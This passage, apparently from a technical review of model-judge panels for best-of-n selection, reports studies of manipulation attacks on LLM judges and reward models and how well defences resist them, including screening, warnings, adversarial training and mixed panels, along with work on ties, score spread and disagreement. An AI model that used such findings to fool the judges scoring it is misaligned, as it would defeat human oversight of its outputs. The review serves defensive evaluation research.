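The Arena-Hard prompt was the worst of the three for Mistral and the best for Llama. Judges on a panel usually share one prompt, so it may be worth testing each judge with several and letting them use different ones.

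Li and colleagues then tuned a prompt against this attack. Mistral's average failure rate over three attacks fell from 61.7% with the Arena-Hard prompt to 17.5% with the tuned one. But OpenChat-3.5, the judge they tuned the prompt on, failed less often with Arena-Hard (2.1%) than with the tuned prompt (6.1%), although they describe the tuned prompt as consistently better than the existing ones.

### Defences for a single judge

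Li and colleagues tested the eight defences on translations, where about 60% of attacks succeeded without a defence. The last column shows how each defence affects the handling of harmless texts. For the three screening methods, it gives the share of these texts that they let through. For the others, it shows how well the judge's scores for these texts held up.

| Defence | Attacks that still succeeded | Normal judging preserved |
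|---|---|---|
| Splitting the text into different units before judging | 16.8% | 29.7% |
| Screening for unnatural passages | 21.7% | 40.0% |
| Screening for unnatural texts as a whole | 27.7% | 43.3% |
| Asking another model to screen for manipulation | 27.3% | 66.7% |
| Separating instructions from the text by strict formatting | 59.8% | 84.1% |
| Marking where the text begins and ends | 61.1% | 93.4% |
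| Warning the judge in its prompt | 61.8% | 93.0% |
| Repeating the instructions after the text | 63.8% | 92.2% |

The methods that stopped most attacks also disrupted normal judging, and the methods that didn't disrupt it stopped almost no attacks. Screening with another model had the best balance and required one extra model call per text. But it rejected a third of harmless texts, so if it rejects good texts as often as others, a best-of-n system would lose its best candidate a third of the time.

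The poor result for warnings contrasts with *To Jev or Not to Jev*, where the larger judges mostly followed an instruction to ignore claims about grading. Such instructions may work for capable judges facing crude manipulation, but not more generally.

### Mixed panels as a defence

In *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, Maloyan (2026) measured how well panels of different models resist attack when they decide by majority vote. An attack counted as successful if it changed a score by at least 2 points or reversed a comparison. The table shows results for the strongest attack, with margins of error of about 5 to 7 points.

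| Judge or panel | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 73.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 72.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 58.2% |
| GPT-4 | 45.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 42.9% |
| Panel of three | 39.4% |
| Panel of five | 26.8% |
| Panel of seven | 19.3% |

Maloyan's headline result is that panels of five to seven models cut the attack success rate by 47 to 55 percentage points, but this is relative to the weakest single judge. The panel of three did about as well as Claude 3 Opus alone. The panel of seven had less than half Claude's rate, but it takes seven times as many model calls. With three filters used together, 42.1% of attacks still succeeded, about the same as with the smallest panel.

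The Condorcet jury theorem doesn't explain these results. It assumes that the judges' errors are independent and that each judge is right more than half the time. Even if the first condition held, by Maloyan's estimate only the two commercial models in the table meet the second under attack. Maloyan suggests instead that models with different architectures make different errors, and calls this a hypothesis that fits the data.

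A calculation from the table supports part of that explanation. If the five single judges voted together and attacks misled each one independently at its own rate, a majority would be wrong 66% of the time, but the panel of five was wrong only 26.8% of the time. Unless the panel's members were much more resistant than the judges in the table, attacks that worked on one member must have been far weaker against most of the others.

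This is what would happen if the attacker had tailored each text to a single model. Maloyan's explanation relies on such attacks only partly transferring to other models. Between open models, 50.5 to 62.6% of transferred attacks still succeeded. In preliminary experiments, panels drawn from one model family gave much less protection, though Maloyan leaves measuring the difference to later work.

### Training judges to resist

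Another option is to make a single judge harder to mislead. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) describes doing this with reward models, which are trained to output a score directly instead of following a judging prompt. They trained each model on manipulated texts and penalised it for scoring them above the originals.

Before this training, three attacks that changed a text's wording succeeded 93 to 99% of the time. A combination of training methods cut the success rates of two of them to 63% and 65% but left the third at 97%. The success rate of attacks that inserted unrelated material fell from 2.33% to 0.03%. Accuracy on ordinary preference tests barely changed, from 63.3% to 62.9%. The high success rates after training understate its benefit because the attackers had a very large budget. For example, one of the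 three attacks needed an average of 276 rounds of edits after training, up from 98.

Protection against one kind of attack often failed to carry over to another. Training a search-ranking model against inserted material reduced the success rate of those attacks from 21.1% to 0.2%, but all three wording attacks became slightly more successful. *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) reports a similar result for a model that marks answers right or wrong. After training on a narrow set of misleading answers, the model still accepted about 32% of unfamiliar ones, while training on a more varied set cut that rate from 30% to 10%.

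Tamber and colleagues also used their reward models to train chatbots, which is a demanding test because a chatbot learns to produce whatever raises its score. An outside model judge preferred the chatbot trained with the more resistant reward model in about 46% of comparisons and the other chatbot in 39 to 43%.

Unlike a panel, a specially trained judge needs no extra calls when in use. But the developer must be able to train the model, which rules out many commercial judges. A system could also use several such judges, though training them all on the same examples might leave them with the same gaps.

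### Near-unanimous judges that are wrong

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) gives the strongest evidence against relying on consensus. The researchers tried several methods of getting chatbots to comply with 100 harmful requests. People then checked 6,642 of the responses that one model judge had flagged as harmful, and found that 5,205 of them, about 78%, were harmless.

The researchers then tested four other safety judges on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses. On average, the judges did little better than chance. Their averaged scores didn't clearly correlate with human ratings of responses from Llama-3.1-8B. On several of the harmful requests, the judges were nearly unanimous but consistently disagreed with people.

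The judges' errors overlapped heavily. The study measured each judge's accuracy on the responses that all the other judges got wrong. Three judges that were 54%, 59% and 51% accurate overall were only 17%, 30% and 23% accurate on those responses. If their errors had been independent, their accuracy would not have dropped like this. A unanimous verdict was therefore much weaker evidence than the same number of independent votes, as with Kohli's nine judges, whose effective number was about two.

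These results come from an unusually hard sample, because every response had already triggered one judge. The judges were also specialised safety classifiers, and none of the attack methods was designed to fool them. But a best-of-n system that picks a text with one judge and uses others to confirm the choice creates a similar situation, because the first judge may have overrated that text.

One attack method was a form of best-of-n selection. It generated up to 10,000 responses per request, which gave the judge many chances to flag a harmless one as harmful. In one comparison, this method appeared to be the most successful, but it became the least successful after the researchers corrected for the judge's false alarms.

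### When a consensus helps

A majority vote helps when a misleading text usually fools fewer than half of the judges. Adding easily misled judges can therefore make a system less safe. If a text has a 10% chance of misleading one strong judge and an 80% chance of misleading each of two weak ones, and the judges err independently, it has a 67% chance of misleading a majority. The padded answers that fooled two of three judges in 2023 are a real example.

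The combining rule also affects how many judges an attacker has to mislead. In the three-judge example, misleading one judge is enough for A to win on the mean, but A needs higher scores from at least two judges to win on the median. The median therefore gives more protection when the judges have different weaknesses, but not when they share the same one.

None of these studies tests an attacker who adapts to a whole panel. Maloyan attributes the panels' success to the attacks being tailored to one model. The chatbots that Tamber and colleagues trained each adapted to a single reward model. RobustJudge includes no panels and leaves attackers who know the defence to future work.

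This is a serious gap because, as *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) points out, defences that withstood fixed attacks have repeatedly failed once attackers optimised against the system in use. Li and colleagues saw a small example with a commercial judging service from Alibaba Cloud. Standard attacks barely changed its scores for one flawed answer, but versions adapted to the service made the overall score vary between about 4 and 8 out of 10. The 19.3% success rate against Maloyan's panel of seven could likewise be much higher for an attacker who can test texts on all seven models.

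## Score spread, ties and lost disagreement

Combining judges usually brings the final scores closer together. In the three-judge example, Judge 1's scores for the three candidates range from 4 to 10, but the panel's means range only from 5.33 to 7.0. Best-of-n selection depends on telling candidates apart, so this narrower spread can make selection worse, depending on what kind of variation the averaging removed.

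### Three kinds of variation

The spread across candidates is how far apart their final scores are, which is 1.67 points for the panel's means. Disagreement among judges is how far apart their scores for a single text are. It is five points for A, which got 10, 6 and 5, and one point for B, which got 7, 7 and 6. Each judge scored each text only once, so the example can't show repeat variation, which is how much a judge's score for the same text changes between runs.

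As in Yorke's test, the judges in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) disagreed substantially with one another, although each was reasonably consistent with itself.

Distinguishing lasting disagreement between judges from variation between runs requires repeated runs. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) treats each score as a sum of contributions from the system under test, the question, the judge, the combinations of these, and the individual run. The study ran each judge three times because a single run can't separate a judge's lasting reaction to an answer from chance. Likewise, Judge 1's score of 10 for text A could reflect a consistent reaction or chance.

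The table shows what happens to each kind of variation under the main combining rules.

| Final result | Spread across candidates | Disagreement among judges | Repeat variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge, one run | Wide, but partly noise | Unknown | Unknown |
| Mean of one judge's repeated runs | Narrower | Unknown | Smaller |
| Mean or median of a panel | Usually narrower | Hidden | Usually smaller |
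| Majority vote | Only a few levels | Hidden | Smaller, except in close votes |
| Consensus ranking | Ranks replace distances | Hidden | Hidden |

### Why a narrower spread can carry more information

Suppose each judge's score for a candidate is the candidate's true quality plus an error, and the errors are unrelated to quality. The variance of the panel's mean score is then the variance of true quality plus the variance of the mean error. Using the earlier formula for the mean error of N judges whose errors have correlation ρ,

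variance of final scores = true variance + error variance × (1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N

Adding judges shrinks only the error term in the variance of the average score. Suppose true quality has a variance of 1, each judge's error has a variance of 2, and the correlation between judges' errors, ρ, is 0.4. One judge's scores have a variance of 1 + 2 = 3 and a standard deviation of 1.73. With five judges, the error term falls to 2 × (1 + 4 × 0.4) / 5 = 1.04, so the average scores have a variance of 2.04 and a standard deviation of 1.43. The scores are closer together, but the share of their variance that reflects quality has risen from 0.33 to 0.49.

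Psychologists who design tests measure reliability with this kind of share. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) recommends checking a judge's reliability before comparing the judge with people.

To compare panels with repeated runs, suppose that half of the error variance the judges don't share comes from scores that vary from run to run. The shared error has a variance of 0.8. The remaining 1.2 then splits into 0.6 for each judge's own lasting error and 0.6 for variation between runs.

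| Method | Standard deviation of final scores | Share of variance that reflects quality |
|---|---|---|
| One judge, one run | 1.73 | 0.33 |
| One judge, eight runs | 1.57 | 0.40 |
| Five judges, one run each | 1.43 | 0.49 |
| Eight judges, one run each | 1.40 | 0.51 |
| Unlimited judges | 1.34 | 0.56 |

The gap between eight runs and eight judges comes from errors that the single judge repeats from run to run. If quality and errors are normally distributed, one judge would put two random candidates in the right order about 70% of the time, five judges 75%, and unlimited judges 77%.

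These scores can still be too noisy to separate two particular texts. *Ask Which, Not How Good* gives a formula for the smallest difference between two systems that a test can reliably detect, 1.96 × √(2 × error variance). For two candidates in this example, that difference is 3.9 points with one judge and 2.8 with five, but the average true gap between two random candidates is only about 1.1 points. A panel would choose better on average, but most of its individual choices would still be uncertain.

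### Spread is a poor measure of quality

A narrow spread can also mean that the judge isn't distinguishing between the texts. In *You're Hired* (2026), a judge gave all ten candidates in one pool 9 or 9.5 out of 10, although their answers visibly differed in quality. The researchers then showed the judge the candidates side by side and told it to give identical scores only to indistinguishable answers. This breaks ties, but the instruction could also produce differences that don't matter.

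A wide spread can be equally misleading. In *Prosa*, Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues (2026) scored 16 models by having three judges check their answers against thousands of yes-or-no criteria. They then removed criteria that every model passed or failed, along with some that gave unstable or apparently inverted results, mostly by a majority vote of the judges. After this, the average gap between neighbouring models rose from 2.22 to 3.26 points out of 100, while the share of unanimous verdicts fell from 87.6% to 83.8%.

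Most of the increase in the gap comes from dividing by fewer criteria, though Malaquias Junior and colleagues describe it as an improvement in discriminative power. A model's score is the percentage of criteria it passes, and filtering cut the criteria from 12,920 to 8,408. Removing criteria that all models pass or all models fail leaves the differences in passes unchanged but divides them by a smaller total. If all the removed criteria had been of that kind, the gap would have grown to 3.41 points with no new information about the models.

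The three judges went from agreeing on at least 14 of the 16 ranks to agreeing on all 16, which is a better sign of improvement. Even this evidence is slightly circular, because one filter removed criteria that the two top models failed and the bottom model passed.

Only the part of the spread that reflects quality is useful, and measuring it takes either human scores or repeated judgments. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, scored answers to 29 questions in 50 repeated trials. Differences between questions accounted for 55.3% of the variance, and run-to-run noise for the other 44.7%. The paper concludes that an 8 and a 9 from single runs aren't reliable evidence of a difference in quality.

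The ratio may be worse in best-of-n selection. The 55.3% includes any lasting errors the judges made, and it comes from comparing answers to different questions. Candidates for one prompt usually differ less, so noise would make up a larger share of their score differences.

### Averaging repeated runs

In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, Lail and Markham (2026) compared best-of-four choices based on a single run with choices based on the mean of eight runs, to test the effect of reducing variation between repeated scores. They used 1,753 examples from RewardBench 2, each with one correct answer and three worse ones. GPT-5.4, with reasoning off and the temperature at 1, gave each answer a whole-number score from 1 to 10. The last row of the table is the remainder, assuming their tie rate counts ties for first place.

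| Result | One run | Mean of eight runs |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer wins outright | 71.7% | 81.5% |
| Tie | 20.4% | 4.5% |
| Wrong answer wins outright | 7.9% | 14.0% |

Accuracy rose by 9.8 percentage points with eight runs instead of one, but Lail and Markham counted every tie as a mistake. A real system has to pick an answer, and a random pick would sometimes be right. If every tie had been between the correct answer and one other, breaking ties at random would have raised accuracy to about 82% for the single run and about 84% for the eight runs, a gap of about 2 points. The gap would be larger if many of the single-run ties involved three or four answers or left out the correct one.

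The averages resolved ties better than chance. Ties fell by 15.9 points, while correct wins rose by 9.8 and wrong wins by 6.1, so on balance about 62% of the former ties went to the correct answer. That is well below the judge's usual accuracy, as expected for the cases that were hardest for the judge.

Three runs achieved about 70% of the gain from eight. Eight runs cost only five times as much as one because the provider charged for the prompt once. Weaker judges gained more. GPT-5.4 nano improved from about 52% to 71.4%. Even at temperature zero, eight runs raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 72.5% to 77.1%. Lail and Markham did not determine whether the gains would last with reasoning on, which may itself reduce the variation between runs.

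They describe the effect as "noise control, not new judgment", and one of their comparisons supports this. As they added runs, GPT-5.4 mini chose the same winner as GPT-5.4 more often, but agreement levelled off at 78.7%. The remaining disagreements could reflect lasting differences between the two models, although the data can't rule out leftover noise.

Adding one sentence to the judge's prompt about what mattered for the type of question, such as the validity of the reasoning in mathematics, raised the eight-run accuracy from 81.5% to 83.6% and cut ties from 4.5% to 3.2%. A typical answer's scores varied about as much from run to run as before, with a standard deviation of 0.31 compared with 0.32. The added sentence therefore seems to have helped the judge distinguish between answers without making its scores more consistent.

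### Fine distinctions from a single run

Many ties come from rounding, because a judge limited to whole numbers from 1 to 10 has to give the same score to texts it rates slightly differently. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, found that coarse scores produced ties in 67% of candidate pairs.

If the judge outputs a number straight away, a single run is enough to calculate the probability-weighted mean of its ratings, which averaging many runs would only estimate. Wang and colleagues found that this mean works better than the most likely rating. They attribute much of the advantage to ties, which were more common when they used the most likely rating than with any other method they tried.

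*TrustJudge* (2025) proves that taking the most likely rating can hide differences in the judge's probabilities, as it did for answers B and C in the sky-blue example. Taking the mean can also hide how spread out they are. A judge that puts all its probability on 8 and one that splits it evenly between 7 and 9 both have a mean of 8.

Reading the score distribution from one run's probabilities works less well when the judge explains its reasoning first. Once the judge has written that an answer is "accurate but incomplete", the score is largely determined, and Wang and colleagues found that such reasoning narrows the distribution. Another run might produce a different explanation and score, and the first run's probabilities can't show that variation. Repeated runs therefore remain useful for judges that reason before scoring.

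### Requiring judges to agree

Some systems accept a preference only if enough judges share it and otherwise declare a draw. Braun and Forell (2026), in *(Towards) Scalable Reliable Automated Evaluation with Large Language Models*, tested this with Elo ratings, a system invented for ranking chess players. Every text starts with the same rating, and the ratings of two texts predict how often the first should beat the second:

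expected result = 1 / (1 + 10^((second text's rating − first text's rating) / 400))

After each comparison, the program updates the rating:

new rating = old rating + K × (actual result − expected result)

Here a win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and K is the step size, typically between 4 and 32. A text rated 100 points above another should win 64% of the time. With K = 32, it gains 11.5 points if it wins. If they draw, it loses 4.5 points to the other text, so draws pull unequal ratings together.

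Braun and Forell had a model write several summaries of each researcher's expertise from the abstracts of that researcher's papers. Five judge models compared every pair, and 20 researchers ranked the summaries of their own work. Neighbouring texts in the ranking were 107 points apart on average when the system required some level of agreement among the judges, and 159 points apart when each judge's verdict updated the ratings separately. At those gaps, the higher-rated text would be expected to win 65% and 71% of the time, respectively.

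By the paper's rule of thumb, a gap of 50 to 150 points is moderate and anything above 150 is strong. Changing only the combining rule therefore moved the typical gap from one label to the other. Part of the difference probably arises because five separate verdicts update the ratings up to five times per comparison, while a consensus verdict updates them once. The wider gaps aren't necessarily more accurate.

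Correlation with the researchers' own rankings is a better test. The table also shows results for one small judge, Llama-3.1-8B, under the same rules.

| Agreement needed for a win | Five judges | Llama-3.1-8B alone |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| 90% | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| 75% | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| 50% | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| No threshold | 0.82 | 0.75 |

The panel did worst when all five judges had to agree, which Braun and Forell attribute to the number of ties. That makes sense, because a unanimity rule treats a four-to-one vote as a tie and so discards useful evidence. But the study is small, with standard deviations of about 0.2 and p-values above 0.1, so it can't establish the size of the effect. It also doesn't support using five judges instead of one, because a single small model got the best result in the table.

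### Dropping the disputed cases

Requiring agreement can look much better if the system leaves disputed cases out of the results. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) gave one judge five wordings of the same prompt. They compared the average of the five scores with a rule that kept an item only if at least three wordings produced the same score. The table shows the correlation with human scores on three datasets. The last column uses the majority score where one exists and the average elsewhere.

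| Dataset | Average, all items | Majority score, disputed items dropped | Majority score or average, all items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upheld | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Topical-Chat | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| LLM-Arena | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

Subasic and colleagues recommend the rule in the middle column, but its advantage depends heavily on which items it leaves out. When the disputed items are included, the majority score does worse than a plain average on two of the three datasets. On the third, Upheld, the majority score seems to be better even with those items included.

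Dropping items without a majority makes sense when validating a benchmark but is risky when choosing among candidates. Only 58.7% of items scored on a scale of more than two points reached a majority. If each of a prompt's four candidates reached a majority independently at that rate, all four would do so only about 12% of the time. The system would usually have to ignore at least one candidate, which might be the best.

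The five votes also came from one judge, so they measure sensitivity to wording, not disagreement between models. Repeating an identical prompt near temperature zero gave a kappa of 0.89, but rewording it lowered kappa to 0.40 on average across models. Some apparent disagreement between judges could therefore come from differences in how developers phrase prompts.

Agreement is more useful for deciding when to trust an answer than for deciding which data to report. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models answered problems with definite solutions. On a set of olympiad problems, the panel was right 73.4% of the time. It was unanimous on 53.4% of the problems, and right on 92.5% of those. The equivalent for best-of-n selection would be to accept the winner when the judges agree and put more effort into the prompts where they don't.

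### What votes and rankings leave out

A majority vote can discard a correct warning. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) studied panels of three model judges that checked claims against conflicting evidence. The judges could report the conflict, but the panels sometimes declared the claim true or false instead. It examined 27 such errors on one dataset. In 14 of them, all three judges made the same mistake. In the other 13, one judge flagged the conflict and the other two outvoted it.

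A system that acted on any single judge's dissent could have caught those 13 errors, about half of the total. It would also have acted on every false alarm, so the benefit depends on how often a lone dissenting judge is right.

Rankings, including those used in the Borda count, don't show how much better one text is than another. In a full ranking, sixteen nearly identical candidates still get ranks from 1 to 16.

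Averaging several judges' ranks restores some gaps between texts, but the size of those gaps mainly reflects how much the judges agree. In the example, the average ranks are 1.67 for B, 2.0 for A and 2.33 for C. If all three judges had ranked the texts in the same order, the averages would be 1, 2 and 3, even if every judge considered the differences trivial. A system that uses the size of the winner's lead has to keep the original scores.

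### Whether disagreement is noise or information

The variance formula treats disagreement as error to average away. That is reasonable when judges differ at random, but some disagreements have identifiable causes.

Song, Zheng and Xu (2026), in *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, had Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 score 32 models' answers to 100 writing tasks. The judges tended to agree less on better models' texts, with a rank correlation of −0.51 between a model's average quality and the judges' agreement. For DeepSeek-R1, the highest-rated model, the judges' scores correlated at only 0.62. But two of the five models with the lowest agreement were base models, which aren't trained to follow instructions and generally write poorly.

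Song, Zheng and Xu argue that obvious flaws are enough to judge weak texts, while strong texts leave judges relying on superficial features such as formatting and tone. There is a simpler explanation for at least part of the pattern. By the same reasoning as the variance formula, two judges' scores have the correlation

(true variance + ρ × error variance) / (true variance + error variance)

With the earlier numbers, this is 1.8 / 3 = 0.60. If the true variance is half as large, the ratio falls to 1.3 / 2.5 = 0.52, even though the judges are no worse. The true variance may be smaller because a strong model produces texts of more even quality.

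The same study gives an example of a disagreement worth keeping. A model wrote an investor pitch for a tutoring company in China, and the judges gave it more than 9 out of 10, all missing that a 2021 policy had banned the business. When the researchers had each judge first write down relevant background knowledge and its own rubric, Gemini still gave the pitch 9.9, but Claude gave it 6.5 and GPT-5.1 gave it 3.7. The mean is 6.7, the same as for a text that all three judges rated slightly above average. A developer who saw the separate scores would have reason to look for a serious flaw.

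Lower agreement doesn't prove better judging, however. When each judge wrote its own rubric, their scores correlated at about 0.24, and giving them the same five headings raised this to about 0.62. Song, Zheng and Xu infer that much of the usual agreement comes from the shared rubric. But judges that apply different criteria would disagree even if each was careful, and the study had no human scores to show which approach was more accurate.

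People also disagree about text quality. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) re-examined human ratings of 400 commit messages, the short notes programmers write to describe changes to their code. Six people rated how well each message described the change, from 0 to 4. They all gave the same score to only 8.5% of the messages, and on 45% their scores were at least two points apart. A single "correct" score hides this disagreement, and averaging the scores from a panel of models can't recover it.

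Model judges can appear to do better than people on the most disputed texts when the judge is compared with the median human score and people are compared with one another, because a median is less noisy than one person's score. On the messages where people disagreed most about how well the reason for a change was explained, GPT-4's agreement with the median was 0.63, while people's agreement with one another was 0.40. When He and colleagues instead compared each person with the median of the other five, agreement was 0.57, and the difference from GPT-4 was no longer statistically significant. In a similar test on code summaries, a person put in the judge's place had an equally large apparent lead.

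Evidence is mixed on whether model judges disagree about the same texts as people do. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) found that the summaries that were hard for model judges weren't generally the ones people found hard. The mismatch was greatest for factual consistency, where a judge has to check claims against the source. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), however, people also disagreed on 21 items that had divided model judges. They preferred the same text in only 57.6% of comparisons but agreed on 92.8% of comparisons of specific attributes. This suggests that they noticed the same features but valued them differently, though 21 items are too few to be sure.

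In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three human examiners and three model judges assessed an essay for the Thai bar exam, and their comments agreed on which legal citation was missing. One examiner treated the omission as a serious fault, the other two placed the essay in an upper band, and the models all chose the middle. The same split appeared on the other two disputed cases for that question. The marking rules supported more than one reading, so clarifying them would address the cause of the split, while adding judges would only have changed which reading prevailed.

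Agreement among models doesn't settle such questions. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared five model judges with three people. Agreement between the models and people was 88% of the level among people for the quality of answers about real-world culture, but 58% and 66% of that level for two more subjective criteria.

*The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) had a panel predict which of two versions of a product would do better with real users. The panel was unanimous on 33 of 109 tests and right on 75.8% of those. Because the second version usually won, that accuracy was no better than chance (kappa −0.10). On 31 tests that both this panel and an earlier one decided unanimously, the two always gave the same verdict. The sample is too small for a firm conclusion about the judges' skill, but it shows that a prediction can be highly repeatable without being useful.

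When judges disagree, a developer can first rerun them and average each judge's scores. If the difference disappears, it was only variation between repeated runs. If it persists, the judges' written reasons may show whether one of them noticed a factual error that the others missed, which the developer can check, or whether they weighed the same features differently, which calls for a clearer rubric. Variation between runs is by itself only a weak sign that a judgment is wrong. In Lail and Markham's data, it distinguished wrong judgments from right ones with a score of about 0.60, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

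## Choosing the best of several texts

Best-of-n selection uses a judge's scores only to pick the best candidate for each prompt. The judge doesn't need to tell easy prompts from hard ones, because answers to different prompts never compete. But developers often check a judge by correlating its scores with reference scores across a whole dataset, and that correlation is higher when the judge can tell easy prompts from hard ones.

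Suppose a judge scores three answers to each of two prompts:

| | Easy prompt | Hard prompt |
|---|---|---|
| True quality of the three answers | 9, 8, 7 | 4, 3, 2 |
| Judge's scores | 7, 8, 9 | 2, 3, 4 |

Across all six answers, the judge's scores correlate with quality at 0.81. But for each of the two prompts, it ranks the answers in reverse order of quality, so it selects the worst one.

Recovery measures how good the selections are. It is the share of the gain from perfect selection over random choice that a judge achieves:

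recovery = (quality with the judge − quality with random choice) / (quality with perfect selection − quality with random choice)

In the example, perfect selection gives an average quality of 6.5, random choice 5.5 and this judge 4.5, so its recovery is −100%. A judge that chose the best answer to the easy prompt and the middle answer to the hard one would average 6, so its recovery would be 50%.

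### A correlation of 0.47 and a recovery of 21%

Landesberg measured the gap between correlation and recovery on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Each prompt had four answers from Llama models, two of them from the same model with the same instructions. GPT-5 scored each answer from 0 to 100 at temperature zero, and Landesberg compared its scores with reference scores from an earlier data release.

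| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Correlation across all answers | 0.47 |
| Correlation within prompts | 0.27 |
| Best answer selected | 31.6% |
| Recovery | 21.0% |
| Pairs of answers with tied scores | 66.5% |

The within-prompt correlation of 0.27 is calculated after subtracting each prompt's average from its scores. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. Agreement within prompts therefore contributes only √(0.26 × 0.19) × 0.27, or about 0.06, to the overall correlation of 0.47. A judge that couldn't tell answers to the same prompt apart at all could still have reached an overall correlation of 0.41.

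GPT-5 used only about 20 of the 101 possible scores, and on 99% of prompts at least two answers tied for the top score. The system chose among the tied answers at random, so the judge helped mainly by ruling out weaker answers.

Results also depend heavily on how similar the candidates are in quality. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful answer to each set, the correlation rose to 0.82 and recovery to 67.2%, although the judge was no better at choosing between close candidates. On 300 prompts from RewardBench 2, recovery was 86.7%. The high accuracy that Lail and Markham measured on that benchmark may therefore not carry over to candidates of similar quality.

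Landesberg's test with candidates from a single model, the usual case, had only 24 prompts. Recovery was 2.2%, which is too uncertain to rely on but gives no reason for optimism. A larger study, *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* by Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), also suggests that judges have trouble with such candidates. They had judges compare six answers to each of 650 questions, showing every pair in both orders. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave inconsistent verdicts on 7.2% of pairs when the answers came from six models of varying ability, and on 25.0% when one model wrote all six.

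Picking the best of several texts is also harder than judging a single pair. In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges could pick out an AI research agent's original work from four to seven versions with planted errors. The judges were less accurate than when they scored the original against one altered version at a time. Some of that drop is expected, because the original has to beat every altered version. If its errors were independent, a judge that is right on 80% of pairs would rank the original above all four rivals only 41% of the time.

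### Separate scores or direct comparisons

If ties are the main problem, having the judge compare answers directly should help. In 7,000 pairs, Landesberg found that direct comparison cut ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%. Some pairs had tied when scored separately even though their reference scores differed. When GPT-5 compared the answers in these pairs directly, it chose one 97.9% of the time, and 78.5% of those choices were correct. The overall recovery figures are somewhat inflated because 500 of the 7,000 pairs included a deliberately unhelpful answer.

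For choosing among four answers, Landesberg merged the comparisons with a Borda count:

| Method | Tied pairs | Best answer selected | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | 65.1% | 31.8% | 20.7% |
| Comparisons merged by Borda | 41.2% | 40.8% | 51.3% |

Landesberg calls the second row exploratory because the data are sparse. Six comparisons are possible for each prompt, but the 3,741 prompts in this test had fewer than two on average, and almost none had all six.

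The result reversed in a stricter test that compared all six pairs for every prompt, with separate scores doing better than comparisons. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge on 100 prompts, recovery was 26.2% with separate scores and 12.3% with comparisons. With GPT-5 on 40 prompts, it was 79.8% and 68.6%, possibly because six calls cover each pair only once, which leaves position bias uncorrected.

These samples are also small. GPT-5's recovery with separate scores was nearly four times as high as on the 5,000 prompts, so the two tests must differ in more than the judging method. Both judges did slightly better with four comparisons per prompt than with all six, probably by chance. It is unclear which method is better, so a developer would need to test both on candidates like those the system will produce.

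### A panel against its best member

Landesberg also tested five judges on a shared sample of 500 prompts:

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

Recovery is close to the within-prompt correlation in every row. This is expected if scores and quality are normally distributed with correlation r, because a candidate that scores one standard deviation above average is then, on average, r standard deviations above average in quality. Selecting by score therefore achieves a fraction r of the gain from perfect selection.

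This relationship gives a rough idea of how a panel would perform, although the study didn't combine the judges. The table assumes that each judge's scores are rescaled to the same spread within each prompt and then averaged. An error correlation of 0.4 is typical of the panels measured so far.

| Panel | Error correlation | Expected recovery | Best member's within-prompt correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
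| All five judges | 0 | 72% | 0.70 |
| All five judges | 0.4 | 55% | 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1-mini | 0.4 | 51% | 0.47 |

By this estimate, all five judges together would beat GPT-5.2 only if their error correlation were below about 0.04. A panel of two similarly good judges would beat either judge alone. Averaging therefore makes most sense when the members are about equally good. If nobody knows which judge is best, the full panel's 55% is still much better than the 41% average for a judge picked at random.

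Tests of actual selection fit this pattern. Lail and Markham blended the scores of GPT-5.4 with those of the weaker GPT-5.4 mini, using eight runs of each. The blend chose the right answer 80.2% of the time on held-out examples, compared with 81.5% for GPT-5.4 alone on the full set. The difference is within the margin of error, but adding the second judge showed no visible benefit.

The largest test of a panel is by Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*. Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers to each question in four sets of mathematics, science and general knowledge questions. The researchers selected answers with various combinations of 33 judges and reward models. The table shows averages across the four sets, with recovery calculated by treating the first answer as a random choice.

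| Method | Correct answer selected | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | 68.4% | 0% |
| Most common final answer | 72.2% | 16% |
| Top-ranked single reward model | 72.7% | 18% |
| Plain average of ten top-ranked reward models | 69.1% | 3% |
| Weaver (weighted panel) | 87.7% | 82% |
| Perfect selection | 91.9% | 100% |

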